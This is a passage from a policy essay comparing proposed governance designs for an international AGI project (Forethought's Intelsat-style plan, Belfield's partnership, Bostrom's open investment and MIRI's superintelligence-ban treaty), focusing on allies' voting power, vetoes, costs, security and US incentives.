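The project would also start with the higher American share, because later members buy in stages. Until some governments had bought equity, the United States alone would have more than two thirds of the votes, and the project would probably choose which company to hire during that period. After that, companies would need to own 22 of the 23 points to keep the Americans at two thirds if the reserve carries votes, but only 12 if it doesn't.

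A drafter could instead measure the two-thirds threshold against all the equity, so that a share without a vote counts as a vote against. If companies own the 23 percent and the reserve does not vote, the founders' 67 points are the only votes left. A major decision needs 66.7 points, so any ally with more than a third of a point could block it alone. The plan's wording fits both this reading, which comes close to requiring unanimity, and the other, which gives Washington two thirds by itself.

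Even if the United States had two thirds of the votes, the founders' count would protect its allies well. The American Shapley value would be only four ninths, because the country could complete a winning coalition only after five allies had joined. Each ally would have an equal share of the remaining five ninths, about 7 percent, however little equity it owned.

The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits this protection. It requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. With 67.5 percent, the United States could release a model, turn away an applicant or rewrite the treaty without any ally's support. An ally that signed the treaty as drafted might therefore have no more power over major decisions than over ordinary ones. Neither the treaty text nor the plan's footnotes address this. The omission is probably a mistake, since Forethought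 warns that many of the specifics are sure to be wrong, and it would be easy to fix by adding the founders' count to the treaty and requiring it for amendments too.

### What the veto would not reach

The appendix's list of major decisions includes the choice of company, limits on the values the company trains into the AI, when to deploy a model or publish its weights, who may join, and how to enforce the rules. The limits on values are partly meant to stop the AI from being loyal to a single country or person.

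The list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, the size of the run or the budget, so the United States would presumably decide these alone. Members would also promise not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations, about 50 times what GPT-4 took by Belfield's figures, without the project's approval. Neither giving that approval nor changing the limit is listed as a major decision. Washington could therefore refuse Japan permission to train its own frontier model, while Japan's vote would not affect an American company's application. This arrangement would be much like an extraterritorial control that allies had agreed to in advance.

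The veto over deployment may also not cover internal use. If the project used a new model only to speed up its own research, the United States might say it had not deployed the model. Allies that care about how the project uses its most capable systems would want the treaty to cover internal use explicitly.

Membership could be expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project spent that much and founders paid in proportion to their equity, the eight allies would together owe $150 billion, or nearly $19 billion each on average, many times Canada's five-year budget for AI computing. In return, members would get profits, votes and the right to buy the best chips. A country outside the project could still buy restricted access to models, but the plan lists the right to buy those chips only as a benefit of membership, so customers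 would be in a worse position than they are now.

### A partnership without decision rights

Belfield's design for a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies is less precise about votes, because he doubts that allies would get any. He ranks the partnership against a private project and a national one on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he calls the choice between the projects a major debate that he is not trying to resolve.

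Some of his reasons concern how the Chinese government would see the project. An American president could secretly plan a surprise attack using advanced AI, but this would be hard if allied governments and companies had to cooperate. A joint project would also have to tell its members when a training run would begin, how long it would last and how much computing it would use. The members could then give a rival a redacted version of this information to reassure it.

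The high ranking for resistance to misuse depends partly on having several decision-makers, but Belfield forecasts that allies would only be notified or consulted. He argues that Washington would still have to keep most participants broadly supportive, and that consulting them would force officials to produce and discuss evidence. Consultation does seem to offer some protection, since an ally with no vote can still ask awkward questions, but a government determined to misuse the technology could stop answering them.

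Belfield's timetable may give allies more leverage than his forecast does. The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance because the current one would already be sold out. They would pay for a larger data centre only if the pilot went well, and would bring in the remaining private and national projects after that. A leading state that broke its promises early would risk losing the later payments. How much this protects allies depends on how much the United States needs their money, and it needs that money less now than when Belfield was writing in September 2024.

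### Buying shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that foreigners could get a stake in AGI without a new international body. One or more companies would develop it under the host government's regulation, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy their shares. Rivals such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively. Bostrom regards the present system as an imperfect version of this, since investors can already buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and many chip firms.

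A shareholder's influence would depend on the kind of share it held. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. Suppose a company has 999 million shares with one vote each and a million with a thousand votes each. The owners of those million shares have just over half the votes with a thousandth of the equity. An ally that bought 200 million ordinary shares would receive a fifth of the profits and have a tenth of the votes, but could never outvote those owners. Bostrom would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely. He also notes that the United States could offer the most powerful shares to countries that cooperate on export controls. This would give the Dutch something in return for lost sales.

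Bostrom's main argument is that American law protects foreign shareholders better than treaty partners. American courts must follow a later act of Congress even if it contradicts a treaty, and some treaties have no effect in American law until Congress passes legislation to carry them out. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. Bostrom's example of a broken agreement is the one between Roosevelt and Churchill, who also promised in 1944 that full atomic cooperation would continue after the war.

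However, compensation protects an ally's money better than its influence. As Bostrom says of defence companies, the American government can restrict foreign investors' voting rights and access to information. It could also forbid the company to sell its best models abroad. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, as worded, made no exception for shareholders. But a disappointed ally can sell its shares, which is a practical advantage over a stake in a joint data centre.

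### A treaty with two seats

The fourth design would stop the race to build advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to ban the development of AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks such an AI would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's plan, and would put nearly all AI chips in monitored buildings.

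An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Its members would decide by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Other countries could join the council's debates only by invitation. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore these recommendations. The council's own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. A review conference every three years would be open to everyone.

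Under the treaty, a Japanese laboratory that wanted to carry out a medium-sized training run, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Japan would have no inspector with that power, even for runs in the United States. The treaty also lets members use force as a last resort against a country trying to build superintelligence. The council would review each use of force afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

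Scher and colleagues defend the small council as flexible, because fewer governments have to agree when the technology changes. They expect it might expand to include countries with particular leverage over AI, so the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have a case for a seat. Only council members would fund the treaty's regular budget, so other countries would have no say but would pay nothing toward it. An ally that believed the warning about extinction might accept this, since it would gain more from the halt than from a vote. An ally that doubted the warning would be giving up its frontier AI industry under rules that two larger powers could change without consulting it.

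| Design | Allies' formal role | What allies can stop | If an ally leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's plan, main text | Votes by equity, and a count of founders | Major decisions, if four founders refuse | It keeps its knowledge, and control of sites on its soil |
| Belfield's partnership, as he expects it | Notice or consultation | Nothing, except by withholding support | It leaves its money behind in American data centres |
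| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholder votes | Depends on the kind of share and how many it owns | It can sell its shares |
| MIRI treaty | Membership, with debate by invitation | Nothing, unless it gets a council seat | It loses the right to own AI chips for most purposes |

### Speed and secrecy

A common objection to a joint project is that it would be slower than a national one, so a competitor might overtake it. Under Forethought's plan, the project would make ordinary decisions about as fast as the US government, because only the US vote would matter. Major decisions would take longer but would not necessarily stall. If each of the eight allied founders independently supported 70 percent of American proposals, 81 percent would get the five allied votes they needed. If proposals needed all eight votes, only 6 percent would get them.

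Setting up the project may take more time than voting within it. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law to the first agreement, which Forethought calls quick, but two years is a long time in AI. Bostrom thinks setting up the project under ordinary company law would be faster, because investors and courts already know how it works, and governments could add a treaty later.

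How much delay matters depends on the size of the project's lead. A month spent debating whether a model is safe to deploy would use up a one-month lead but only a small part of a one-year lead. Forethought proposes building the lead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for the ability to pause at dangerous moments. But pausing a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so allies would be funding a faster project that only the United States could slow down, unless they used the shared off-switches.

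Secrecy is the other practical worry, and Belfield acknowledges the precedent of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. He replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its Five Eyes partners, and that American security agencies could guard the project. An allied project should also be compared with the private companies that hold the secrets now. RAND, an American research organisation, rates protection against theft from level 1 to level 5. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An allied project might be easier to steal from than a national one and still be much safer than the companies were then.

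Stopping a hostile state would take level 4 or 5. Belfield writes that staff might then have to undergo background checks covering their finances and private lives, get permission to travel, and work in small windowless rooms. Many secure sites also require employees to be citizens of the host country, but a multinational project with that rule would lose some of the foreign researchers it was supposed to attract.

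The two plans also put the computers in different places. Belfield's would put the data centres in the United States, where they would be easier to guard against theft. Forethought's would disperse them, which would make them harder for the United States to seize but give spies more sites to target.

### One project or several

Forethought's plan deliberately creates a monopoly so that the project could slow down without losing to a rival. Forethought acknowledges that a central project could concentrate power and reduce innovation compared with regulated private companies. It hopes that the founding governments would check one another, since each would fear being dominated by the others and few democratic leaders want to become dictators.

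That hope is reasonable for deployment, where four founders could refuse, but weaker for anything the United States could decide alone. Bostrom prefers to keep the company and the government separate so that each limits the other. He does not take a side on whether there should be one company or many. With several companies, an ally refused by one could turn to another, although an American export order would stop all of them from supplying it.

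MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first drafted the plan. He now thinks it less likely that AI will suddenly and drastically accelerate its own development, and more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people want. Both changes weaken the argument for a monopoly by making it less important that somebody be able to halt development. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that the organisation does not currently plan to continue.

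### Why Washington might agree

Forethought argues that the American government would gain money and talent from its allies, who could also promise the project first access to advanced chips. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might expand faster if governments guaranteed to buy what they made. American researchers might also be more willing to join the project and accept strict security if one president did not control it. Allies could also threaten to close their markets to American AI products or forbid their citizens to work on them.

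How persuasive these arguments are depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is one of the better arguments, but companies are already paying it. If they expect AI to transform the economy and military power within a year or two, they would give up much more for a secure supply chain, and allied threats would be more believable because the allies would fear being left powerless. Forethought thinks an agreement is more likely if leaders hold the second view, but that they are more likely to hold the first.

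The second case could also have the opposite effect, since a president who expected a permanent lead would have little reason to share control. The United States gets 52 percent under the plan, which is meant to make the request small enough to accept. Even so, MacAskill concedes that Washington might not tolerate shared off-switches, and he mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

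Governments have so far agreed to much less. The ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 resolved to set up working groups, not a shared laboratory. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. In 2025, Bostrom called it a remote prospect that the United States and China would both close their own projects in favour of a joint one.

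### Where the satellite comparison breaks down

Intelsat is the main precedent for Forethought's plan, and Forethought's earlier study of it discusses several ways in which AI differs from communications satellites.

The most serious difference between Intelsat and a joint AI project is probably military use. Armed forces could build their own satellites for secret messages and leave civilian traffic to Intelsat. Military and civilian uses of a general AI model can't be separated so neatly, because the same system might write a tax form and look for flaws in an enemy's network. Even with satellites, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. The study proposes limiting full access to a few trusted countries, which makes the project easier to agree on but leaves more allies outside.

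Private companies are also in a stronger position today than in the early satellite era. The American government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets, whereas AI companies have their own investors, chips and plans. Belfield thinks that buying them out would cost trillions of dollars and that seizing them would meet fierce legal and political resistance, so any project would need their willing cooperation. A company may not want a contract from an international body if it expects to earn more by building AGI for itself.

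The enormous value of AGI could make allies more willing to join, because even a small share might be worth accepting. But it also raises the reward for breaking the agreement. Unlike taking over Intelsat, which would have gained a country a telephone business, taking over an AGI project might give it a lasting advantage over everyone else.

In one respect, allies start from a better position than they did in 1964. The United States could build satellites without European technology, but it can't yet make the most advanced AI chips without its allies. Forethought adds that allies could lose this advantage if the United States built up its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

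Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft AGI treaty is an interim one, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrived before 2040, the allies could be negotiating those arrangements after the project had succeeded, when the United States would least need Dutch machines or British researchers. Allies would do better to settle the permanent voting rules before the first large data centre opens.
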